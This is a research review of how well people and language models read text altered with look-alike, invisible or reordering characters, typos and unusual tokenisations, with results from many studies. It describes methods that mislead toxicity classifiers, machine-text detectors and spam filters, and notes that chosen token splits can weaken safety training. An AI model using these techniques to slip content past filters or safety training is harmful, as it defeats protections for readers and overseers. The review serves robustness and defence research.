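Eger and colleagues asked their annotators to recover the original text exactly, which is the strictest test of reading. Some of the Durham students would have failed it, because half of them did not understand a few of the words, even though they understood the sentences. Legibility ratings are more lenient, since a reader who sees "ban" where the original was "man" will call it perfectly legible. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words for this reason, but longer words can mislead in the same way.

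A fair comparison gives people and models the same task. In the GPT-3 test, the model had to produce each word, whereas the workers had only said that they could read it, so the test may overstate the gap. The lack of context tends to understate it, because readers of a whole sentence can often guess a word that they could not decipher alone. Seth and colleagues therefore regard their ratings as a lower limit on what people can read.

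In the survey of 378 people, the attacks' success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Every altered text had already misled a classifier. If people only have to choose the right label, about 72% of the texts count as successful attacks. If people must also not suspect the text, the figure is at most 40% and could be as low as 12%, depending on how many of the correctly labelled texts also went unsuspected.

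Whether a study should measure if readers notice the changes, as well as if they can read the text, depends on the text's purpose. An insult with digits in place of letters still hurts a reader who notices the digits, but a phishing message has to look ordinary as well as legible. In an experiment described in *The science of word recognition* (Larson, 2005), readers missed 13% of misspellings that kept the outline of a word, such as "tesf" for "test", and 7% of those that did not, such as "tesc". How ordinary a message looks also depends partly on which word changes, and brand names may be especially easy to fake. *Are brand names special words?* (Perea, Baciero and colleagues) found that visual similarity affected how people responded to misspelt brand names but not to misspelt common words. *One more trip to Barcetona* (Perea, Labusch and colleagues, 2023) reports that people often accept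 "amazom" as the real name but not "amazot".

Many claims that altered text is still readable rest on very few readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues list sixteen earlier papers on attacks, of which three used no human readers and nine used ten or fewer. If three randomly chosen people all read a text correctly, up to 63% of readers in general could still fail to read it, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten people, the limit is 26%. A larger survey can have the same problem if only a few people judge each text. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' own survey, 378 adults judged more than 3,000 texts between them, which is enough to compare attack methods but not to decide whether a particular text is readable.

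Most of the psychological experiments here tested university students, who are practised readers. Testing more of them would not show how children or people with dyslexia would cope. Results from one language also cannot safely be applied to another. Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, showed jumbled sentences very quickly, one word at a time, to people who spoke both Hebrew and English. These readers coped with the jumbled English but did strikingly badly with the Hebrew.

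## Experiments on models given altered but readable text

In an early paired test in 2019, Eger and colleagues gave people and models text altered in the same ways. Models have improved greatly since then, but their scores are still hard to compare with people's because the two have rarely done the same task.

### VIPER

VIPER ("visual perturber") replaces each character in a text, with probability p, by one that looks similar. Eger and colleagues chose the replacements in three ways.

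| Method | Where the replacements come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | characters whose 24-by-24-pixel pictures are most alike | "h" may become "b" |
| Descriptions | characters that Unicode's official names describe as the same letter in the same case | "a" may become "à" |
| Accents | one hand-picked accented form of each letter | "c" becomes "ĉ" |

Six university employees and students with native or near-native English typed what they thought the original sentences were. Even at p = 0.8, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, whichever method Eger and colleagues had used to alter the text. Accents made almost no difference, as the readers reproduced 75% of the accented sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. Most of their errors on accented text were therefore probably copying mistakes.

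The models also performed four other tasks. The table gives the relative drop in performance for replacements from the description method. This drop is the performance lost on altered text divided by the performance on the original.

| Task | What the model had to do | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | turn spelling into sounds | 40% at p = 0.1 |
| Parts of speech | label each word as a noun, verb and so on | over 40% at p = 0.4 |
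| Phrase grouping | mark noun phrases, verb phrases and so on | larger than for parts of speech |
| Toxic comments | detect insults, threats and obscenity | 30% at p = 0.9 |

The largest drop in any test was 82%. The comment classifier was affected least, but even at p = 0.1 the alterations lowered its toxicity score for 24.1% of the toxic comments. They raised the score for only 3.2% of the harmless ones. The effect depended on which words were altered. In 55% of the cases where the score fell, the altered words included at least one from a list of 20 offensive words.

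None of this damage came from a subword tokeniser. Most of the models used a version of ELMo, a 2018 system that builds a vector for each word from its individual characters, and the pronunciation model read characters directly. Each character had its own vector, but training had not given similar vectors to characters that look alike. For example, the nearest neighbours of "e" included several unrelated Chinese characters. Look-alikes can therefore cause trouble even when words are not split into unfamiliar pieces, because a model that receives every letter separately still has to learn which letters resemble each other.

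### Three defences against VIPER

Eger and colleagues then tried to protect the models in three ways. They used adversarial training, altering 20% of the characters in the training data. They also replaced each learned character vector with the pixels of an image of the character, so that characters that look alike started with similar vectors. The third defence was a rule that replaced every non-standard character with the standard one that looked most like it.

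| Defence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | at p = 0.5, regained 17 percentage points of the original score on phrase grouping and 12 on parts of speech; no help with pronunciation |
| Picture vectors | large gain on pronunciation; slight harm on parts of speech and phrase grouping |
| Both together | better than either alone; about 20 points regained on parts of speech at p = 0.5 |
| Replacement rule | almost full recovery from accents; for the description method, worse than the two combined except on toxic comments |

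Training on random replacements that did not look like the originals also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from practice with damaged text in general. No defence was enough against heavy alteration. At p = 0.9, even adversarial training and picture vectors together left phrase grouping below 60% of its original score.

### Comparing scores for people and models

The readers' 93% cannot be compared directly with the models' drop of up to 82%, because the readers recovered text, while the models labelled it or converted it to sounds.

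The percentage of characters a model recovers can overstate how well it reads the text. If each character had an independent 7% chance of being wrong, about 30% of five-letter words would contain an error. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in a few difficult words.

Eger and colleagues scored pronunciation as the inverse of the error count, so a 40% drop in the score means that errors rose by two thirds. For toxic comments, pure guessing scores 0.5. If a classifier started at 0.97, for example, a 30% drop would leave it at 0.68, more than 60% of the way to guessing. Toxic comment classification seems the least affected task, but its performance may have worsened more than the percentage suggests.

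Comparing results within each group avoids this problem. The readers found accents much easier than the replacements from the description method, whereas the models' performance fell by almost the same amount with both. Characters were evidently hard for these models for different reasons than for people.

### Changes that should not show at all

In 2021, Boucher and colleagues tested the extreme case, alterations that should leave the text looking the same on screen. They used homoglyphs, invisible characters and two kinds of alteration that exploit control characters.

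| Class | What is in the stored text | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | extra code points that draw nothing | the original text |
| Homoglyphs | look-alikes with other code points | the original text, or nearly so |
| Reorderings | characters in a different order, plus controls that set the display direction | the original order |
| Deletions | extra letters, each followed by a backspace | the original text, without the extra letters |

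In one reordering, the screen showed "Send money to account 1234", but the digits were stored as 4321, and a translation model used 4321 in its French sentence. Deletions are less practical for an attacker, because text copied from the screen usually omits the deleted letters.

The experiments covered translation, detecting toxic comments, analysing sentiment, recognising names, and entailment, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each text could contain up to five changes, each being, for example, one homoglyph or one reordering. One change significantly harmed performance, and three made most of the models useless.

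| Task | Texts | Result with up to five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (IBM's open model) | 250 | performance fell by up to 75% |
| Entailment | 100 | the model gave a label chosen in advance up to 80.0% of the time, against about 33% with no changes |
| Names | 500 | chosen label obtained up to 90.2% of the time |
| Sentiment | 500 | chosen label obtained up to 79.2% of the time |

The figure for names overstates the attack's effect, because an attack counted as a success if the chosen label appeared on at least one token of the output. Some sentences would probably have met that standard without being altered.

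Invisible characters had no effect on the models that detected toxic comments, recognised names and classified sentiment. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained such characters or that their tokenisers ignored them. The second explanation fits the name and sentiment models, which were BERT and a smaller version of it, because BERT's normaliser deletes format characters.

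Boucher and colleagues tested a general defence against all four classes by turning the altered sentences into pictures and reading them back with text-recognition software. This stopped every attack on the translation model except some that used homoglyphs. It also lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it.

### Look-alikes and larger models

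The models in these experiments were small by current standards. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) applied the same four classes of alteration to computer code and tested three of OpenAI's GPT models, including a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. The models were asked whether the code matched a description, and their performance fell as the share of altered characters rose from 20% to 100%. However, the correct answer was always "Yes", so a model that gave that answer every time would have looked perfectly robust. It is also hard to call a "No" a misreading, since code full of foreign letters often would not run.

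Recent chatbots handle look-alikes much better. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to make homework questions that students could read but chatbots would get wrong. Replacing a few letters was not very effective. ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer a well-known question about irrational numbers after the researchers altered nearly all of its characters, which made the question hard for people to read.

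Some of this success comes from memorisation. When Alexander and colleagues deleted the word "rational" from the same question, the models silently restored it, presumably because the question appears in many textbooks. A model may therefore complete a familiar question without deciphering the altered letters.

The models failed when an unrecognised look-alike replaced a number that mattered. In one version of the question, students had to prove that the product of 7x and y is irrational, with a look-alike in place of the "7". ChatGPT wrote a proof about x and y instead. Its verdict, "true", is correct with or without the 7, so marking only the verdict would have missed the error.

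The best paired test of recent models uses Chinese. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered characters in social media posts by splitting them into visible parts or replacing them with similar shapes from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") becomes 力口, two ordinary Chinese characters, or カロ, two Japanese letters. Two annotators, shown each altered form without context, named the original 99.13% of the time. A high score was likely because the researchers had already discarded forms they could not recognise themselves.

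Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then labelled posts as hostile, abusive, benign or too unclear to judge. They kept only 75.7% of their correct labels after the posts were altered, but overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 percentage points because many wrong labels became right. In a smaller, balanced set of posts, the models labelled about 65% of the originals correctly. If that holds for the whole test, about 16 labels in every 100 went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. Many of these posts were borderline, and human annotators also agreed only modestly, scoring 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

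The net loss still follows the pattern one would expect if altered characters were the cause.

| Words altered | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the words that decide the label | 4.4 points |
| Only the other words | 2.1 points |
| Both | 8.5 points |

Wang and colleagues also partly solved the problem of comparison by having each model write down the characters it had read, then the message it took them to stand for, and finally its label. The first mistake was in reading the characters in 16.7% to 33.8% of cases, in recovering the message in 9.6% to 14.6%, and in the label alone in 26.5% to 38.9%, depending on how exact a match the researchers required. If they had recorded only labels, they would have wrongly attributed many errors of judgement to the altered characters. The models' reading errors are still not directly comparable with the annotators' 99%, because the models transcribed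 whole posts and the annotators transcribed only single characters.

When the models received text, shapes from other scripts did more harm than splitting. In the balanced set, the models kept 76.2% of their correct labels with the foreign shapes and 83.6% with split characters. A likely reason is that カロ looks like 加 but has unrelated code points, whereas the split form uses 力 and 口, which are common characters in Chinese text. The order reversed when the models received pictures of the posts, with 80.7% kept for foreign shapes and 78.1% for split characters. Warning the models about the alterations added at most 1.5 points. Pictures are not a complete remedy either. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that models which accept images do sharply worse on words and idioms that have been cut up and recombined, although people can still read them.

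### Typos and scrambled letters

Cao and colleagues concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 could handle even unnaturally scrambled text almost perfectly, according to *Word Form Matters* (2025). *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) likewise describes GPT-4 as approaching human resilience to misspellings.

Answering questions about such text is harder than restoring it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in each question, either by replacing one character in the word with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. Their four tests covered reading comprehension, everyday physical knowledge, the continuation of short passages, and school mathematics. The relative drops below are calculated from their average scores.

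| Model | Accuracy on original text | Drop with wrong keys | Drop with swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 21% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 19% | 22% |

Adding fillers such as "um" had little effect on the open models, so longer questions were not the cause.

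Some of this loss comes from changed numbers rather than a failure to read. If a swap turns "48" into "84", the result is still a valid number, and a person would get the sum wrong too. Zhu and colleagues checked this using mathematics problems that the four smaller models had solved in their original form. After letter swaps, the models got 77% wrong when a number had been changed and 33% when it had not. Changed numbers may also explain an odd result for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. In mathematics it lost 15 points with swaps and only 4 with wrong keys, but on the other three tests it lost an average of 2 points with swaps and 11 with wrong keys. Without human scores on the same questions, nobody can tell how much of the loss in mathematics reflects a gap between people and models.

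The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of a sample of mathematics problems when they were unaltered and 79% with letter swaps, but 93% when 20% of the words contained typical scanning errors. The scanning errors broke up the text more than the swaps did. According to Zhu and colleagues, the scanning errors did little harm because their fragments followed familiar patterns, whereas the swaps produced fragments unlike those in the models' training data.

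In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully that their changes preserved the meaning. Human experts and a language model examined samples, and 99.8% of the cases they judged still contained everything needed to answer. The changes included typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing function words. The most damaging of these lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points over six multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.4. These are worst-case figures, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about 2%. The similar losses of GPT-5 and Llama don't show that they are equally robust, because a model that is already close to guessing has fewer points to lose.

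Larger models seem to be more robust to typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that at a typo rate of 10%, the relative drop in scores was 9.9% for small versions of Google's Gemma and 3.7% for large ones. Further training to follow instructions raised the models' scores but did not make them more robust.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points in the tests by Romanou and colleagues, whereas GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning than without it. The GPT-5.4 result rests on only 100 questions per test, so chance could easily shift the scores by several points. In one test, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 3 points higher with swapped letters than without them. This is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning makes typos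 more harmful, but neither study suggests that it removes the problem.

### Small classifiers

Small classifiers are still easy to mislead with look-alike characters. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text by replacing some characters in such text with homoglyphs. The detector was built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

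| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 87% |
| 10% | 30 | 68% |
| 15% | 45 | 60% |
| 20% | 60 | 59% |
| 30% | 89 | 59% |

At each rate of replacement, the detector's average score was almost the same as the share of texts it detected, so it seems to have scored most texts close to 0 or 1. The initial 100% detection rate was partly a response to formal prose, since at the same threshold the detector also classified 76.3% of scientific abstracts by human authors as machine-written.

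Small classifiers appear to account for most of the remaining risk from look-alike and invisible characters. A few such characters can reverse a classifier's output, and people who want to get past a filter have a reason to use them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both kinds survive delivery by text message, so these changes also work outside the laboratory. Large models often recover the intended text, especially if it is familiar or can be guessed from the surrounding words.

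The case is weaker for other alterations. Typos still lower large models' scores by several points, and an altered number can spoil an answer without any sign that something is wrong. The comparison between small and large models is also uneven, because Boucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes to small models, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave large ones random typos. Measuring how much of the risk has gone would require giving a small classifier and a leading model the same altered texts and the same task, which none of these experiments did.

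## Experiments that change only how the text is split

Altering a character usually introduces foreign tokens as well as an unfamiliar split. To isolate the effect of the split, researchers give the model a non-canonical tokenisation of the unaltered text, so any fall in accuracy must come from the split.

### Twenty benchmarks in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, 11 of them multiple-choice and nine with written answers. Instruction-tuned models are trained first to continue text and then to answer requests. The models received each question in three tokenisations. The first was the normal, or canonical, one. The second broke up the canonical tokens at random, with every possible split equally likely. The third made each character a separate token. The table shows how much of its original performance each model kept on average.

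| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The first two models did surprisingly well with splits that their training had not included. The models that scored higher on normal text also kept more of their performance.

The averages combine tasks with very different losses. With random splits, Qwen lost 1 point on trivia questions and 16.8 on working out what a pronoun refers to. With one token per character, OLMo's score on a set of difficult school science questions fell from 77.0% to 32.4%. By the measure in the table, it kept 42% of its performance. But guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, so OLMo's lead over guessing fell from about 52 points to 7.

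Finer splits generally reduce performance more. Zheng and colleagues varied how finely the text was split by making the tokeniser skip some of its merges at random, and performance declined as the number of tokens grew.

### Tasks that improved

Zheng and colleagues also built four tasks in which individual letters or digits should matter, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them to see whether an unusual split could help.

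| Task | Split | Canonical score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell a given string | single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

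The gain in arithmetic plausibly comes from how the digits are grouped. Llama's tokeniser groups them in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849 / 207 / 991 / 3. Grouping from the right gives 8 / 492 / 079 / 913, which is where a person would put the commas, and the last group is then always units, the one before it thousands, and so on. The 14.3-point gain on code is harder to explain, but Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling.

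However, not every task that involves spelling benefits. With one token per character, Llama lost 15.3 points on CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, which asks models to rearrange letters, words and sentences. Even so, the four gains show that an unfamiliar split is not harmful in itself. Its effect depends on whether the new pieces suit the task.

### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, respond very differently. When Zheng and colleagues gave them requests split into single characters, they wrote near-gibberish, such as "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. After the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers, models from the same families wrote mostly normal English.

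Zheng and colleagues propose that both base and instruction-tuned models recognise the words but treat the odd splits as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written.

To find out which part of the tuning mattered, they trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on requests and answers, changing one feature of the training at a time.

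| Change to the training | Answers to requests split into characters |
|---|---|
| None | mostly normal words (spelling score 0.786) |
| The model also learned to predict the requests | still coherent |
| The labels "Question" and "Answer" replaced the usual markers | still coherent |
| Nothing separated the request from the answer | gibberish (0.070) |
| The first part of an answer took the place of the request | mostly gibberish (0.181) |

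The spelling score is the share of common words in the answer. The last two rows support the explanation. In both, training had removed the distinction between another person's text and the model's reply, and the model went back to continuing the text it was given.

Two further tests separated recognising a word from writing fluently. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B had to repeat a word split into single characters. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so they recognised the words about equally well. In the second, the models had to pick the misspelt word from a pair. One was misspelt but split normally, and the other was spelt correctly but split into characters. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. With 500 words, 55.8% is slightly too high to be chance, but both models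 had trouble telling an odd split from a misspelling.

These tests explain why the answers are fluent, but not how models learn to recognise the words. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and measured how far its internal vectors for a new split were from those for the canonical split. During the first stage of training, this distance shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The same happened when they added typos. The model also became better at programming problems with unusual splits, gradually at first and then sharply when instruction tuning began. Its scores with normal splits rose at the same time, so part of the jump may reflect a better model overall.

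### Languages other than English

English is an easy case because tokeniser vocabularies are usually built from text that includes a lot of English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six benchmarks.

| Model | Relative drop with random splits | Relative drop with single characters |
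|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice those that Zheng and colleagues measured in English. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Ghosh and Jyothi also allowed splits that cross the boundaries between canonical tokens. But in their own results, English was among the most stable languages, and losses were larger in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Larger models did slightly better. On questions about a passage, the relative drop was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

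Random splits also produce more tokens, which could itself lower accuracy. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with at most 5% more tokens than the canonical one. Accuracy on science questions in 24 languages still fell by an average of 2.8 points, with a drop of 7.8 points in Hungarian and almost none in English. They conclude that the gap largely persists. That seems too strong, because unrestricted random splits lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Qwen3-8B, whose normal scores match those in this test. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference is due to length, since the restricted splits may also leave more words intact.

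Languages that Ghosh and Jyothi left out of their main comparison provide a better test of whether unfamiliar splits cause the harm. Qwen's tokeniser normally splits Bengali, Tamil and several other South Asian languages almost into single characters, whereas Gemma's uses longer pieces. Single-character splits are therefore close to normal for Qwen but unusual for Gemma. In seven such languages, these splits lowered Qwen's average score on the science questions by 9% and Gemma's by 24%. In the 27 main languages, where such splits are unusual for both models, the drops on the same benchmark were 16% and 27%. Qwen's loss was much smaller where the splits were close to normal, while Gemma's changed little. However, Qwen's normal scores in the seven languages were also closer to chance, so they had less room to fall.

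### Split words and errors in ordinary text

Tokenisers also split many words in ordinary text. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make more mistakes when this happens, in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*. They left the texts unaltered and scored how badly the tokeniser had broken up the words in each. They then compared the average score of the texts a model got wrong with that of the texts it got right. They did this for four models on seven tasks, which gave 28 comparisons.

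The best measure heavily penalised pieces to which the model assigned a low probability in context. It was significantly higher for the wrong answers in 17 of the 28 comparisons, where chance alone would produce one or two. A simple count of split words was significantly higher for the wrong answers in 12. In a few cases the pattern was reversed. For example, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the texts Llama got right had more split words than those it got wrong.

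A correlation between split words and errors is much weaker evidence than the experiments above, because tokenisers mostly split rare words, which are also hard for other reasons. A question about an obscure town is likely to contain a split name, but the model may get it wrong because its training data hardly mentioned the town. The best measure makes this problem worse because it directly scores how unexpected the words are.

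Length is another possible cause. When the task was to find all the names in a sentence, the number of tokens alone predicted errors in all four models. So did the total penalty, but the average penalty per word didn't predict errors in any of them. Pawar and colleagues call poor tokenisation a weak cause of errors and claim only a correlation. Zheng and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each question with itself, split in different ways.

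### How models put words back together

A model that can read "cats" when it is split into "ca" and "ts" must combine the pieces somewhere. Language models process token vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that are single tokens for Llama-2-7B and split them at random into two to five pieces. At each layer they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the whole word's vector than to any other token's. They then repeated the test with typos.

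| Change to the word | Whole word found at the best layer | Found in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| New split, same letters | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Typo | about 40% | 66% |

The figures for the best layer are stricter, because the other measure counts a word as matched if it matches in any of the 32 layers. On both measures, the model undid a changed split much more easily than a changed string.

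Benchmark scores support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 17% of its accuracy on three tests of physical knowledge, passage continuation and school mathematics when the text was split at random throughout. The same model lost 21% to 23% on similar tests when Zhu and colleagues added typos to only 10% of the words. Altering a string evidently reduces accuracy by more than the unfamiliar split alone would, most obviously because some of the original letters are missing or out of order.

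Even if a vector resembles the whole word, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, Kaplan and colleagues split each country's name into two tokens and asked Llama for the capital. Llama answered 88% correctly, compared with 95% for unsplit names. When they cancelled the few feedforward updates that matched the country's name, accuracy fell to 41%. Cancelling the same number of randomly chosen updates lowered it only to 74%, so the model does appear to rely on the rebuilt word.

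Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found further evidence of this process. Llama-2-7B's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything useful. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a token and its neighbours from the vector at each layer. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of such a word, but not at other tokens, probably because the model replaces information about the pieces with information about the word. However, the classifiers could detect only simple patterns, so the information about the pieces may remain in another form.

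Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, investigated why some splits work better than others. They compared the vector at the last piece, near the end of the network, with the vector for the unsplit word. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Word | Split | Similarity to the unsplit word |
|---|---|---|
| folder | fo / lder | 0.94 |
| food | fo / od | 0.51 |
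| poor | po / or | 0.91 |
| error | err / or | 0.48 |

Busigin and Pinter used thousands of such pairs to separate the two steps. "Poor" and "error" end in the same token, so any difference at that token has to come from the first token, through attention. For such pairs, copying the output of the second layer's attention from the successful word into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between failure and success on average. "Folder" and "food" begin with the same token, and for pairs like these, copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the output of the feedforward network closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore carries a signal from the earlier token, and the feedforward network combines that signal with the last token. The same two steps occurred in all twelve models they tested, although some models needed more layers than others.

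How well a model rebuilds a split word affects what it predicts next. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

Splitting a word between its meaningful parts can do more harm than splitting it elsewhere. When "advanced" was split as "ad / vanced", Llama-2-7B predicted almost the same continuations as after the normal word. When it was split as "advance / d", the model predicted endings such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word like "draft" or "diet". An invisible character that divides "funding" into "fund" and "ing" may therefore do more harm than a reader would expect from two familiar pieces.

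Busigin and Pinter needed the unsplit word for comparison, so they could study only words that have their own token, which rare words usually lack. In a separate test of words that the tokeniser always splits, Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama the vector from each word's last piece and asked it to repeat the word. For 22.6% of the words, Llama failed whichever layer the vector came from.

### Average and worst-case splits

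The results of Zheng and colleagues are averages over random splits, and an average says little about what happens if someone chooses the split to cause an error. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, averaged over all questions and all their splits. There are two extreme ways to reach that figure:

- 5% of the questions fail with every split, and the rest never fail. Choosing the split then makes no difference, and worst-case accuracy is also 95%.
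- Every question fails with 5% of its splits. Someone who could search all the splits would find a failure for every question, so worst-case accuracy is zero.

Average accuracy across splits is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, but it sets no lower limit. Random testing can easily miss failures that occur on only a few of each question's splits. If each question fails on 5% of its splits, testing ten random splits per question would reveal a failure in only about 40% of the questions, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

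Real models show at least some of the second pattern. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B the same programming and mathematics problems with many different splits. As they tried more splits, the model solved a larger share of the problems with at least one split, including some that it failed with the normal split. Success can therefore depend on the split, so a search might find splits that make the model fail.

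Steger and colleagues measured the worst case. They trained a small Llama model on puzzles about letters in words. It scored 94% with canonical splits, 29.8 points less with random ones, and 6.1% when a program searched for splits that favoured a wrong answer. Letter puzzles are probably an unusually sensitive task, and a model of this size is less robust than a large one, so the figure does not apply to chatbots in general. Earlier work on English, which Ghosh and Jyothi cite, found that deliberately chosen splits can also weaken a model's safety training.

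Someone who can only type text into a chatbot cannot freely choose how the tokeniser splits it, but they can influence the split by where they put a typo or an invisible character. The two splits of "advanced" show how much the position can matter.

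## Experiments that change only the tokeniser

Qwen and Llama differ in size, design and training data as well as tokeniser, so comparing them cannot show which tokeniser handles altered text better. For TokSuite, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same design and data mix but different tokenisers. They concluded that tokeniser design affects robustness more than model size or amount of training does. Their results support this for styled characters, as in "Ｐｙｔｈｏｎ", but not for typos.

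### How TokSuite works

Each model has about one billion parameters and the same design as Llama 3.2. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The models also started training from the same random numbers. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each entry a single starting vector, so "the" began with the same vector in every model that had a token for it.

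The test is built on 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", each with four possible answers. Native speakers translated them from English and wrote altered versions. Together with smaller sets on arithmetic and science, these make 4,941 items. A program scores each possible answer by the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length, and takes the highest-scoring one, so the model does not write anything.

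The test uses questions that most of the models already answered correctly. This makes losses easy to see but probably exaggerates them, because a model that was right by luck may fail after any change. Rewording the English questions without misspelling anything lowered scores by 8% on average.

TokSuite's English items cover 42 kinds of alteration, with about 28 items for each, so one question can shift the result for a kind by 3 or 4 percentage points. The overall averages include some items that spell Chinese in Latin letters or draw a molecule with keyboard symbols, which are not small flaws in otherwise normal text. TokSuite has no human scores for comparison.

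### Calculating the relative drop

TokSuite measures the share of its original accuracy that a model loses on altered text, and reports this relative drop as a decimal. The models with the ByT5 and Llama 3.2 tokenisers illustrate the measure for English noise, which includes typos, scanning errors, missing spaces and homoglyphs. The accuracies on altered text are calculated from the published drops.

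| Tokeniser | Original text | Altered text | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | (0.90 − 0.77) / 0.90 = 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | (1.00 − 0.85) / 1.00 = 0.15 |

ByT5 has the slightly smaller drop, but the Llama model answers more of the altered questions correctly. A small drop can therefore come with low accuracy.

Altıntaş and colleagues also took the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser and applied a method that converts token probabilities into byte probabilities. The model's accuracy on altered questions fell from roughly 64% to 54%, even though its average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17. The drop shrank because accuracy on the original questions fell even more, from 86% to 65%.

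### Results by tokeniser

The table shows seven of the fourteen tokenisers. Apart from the accuracies, the figures are relative drops.

| Tokeniser | Accuracy on original text | Average drop | English noise | Noise in other languages | Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| ByT5 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Comma | 84% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
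| XGLM | 86% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 84% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Tekken | 85% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| All fourteen | 84% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

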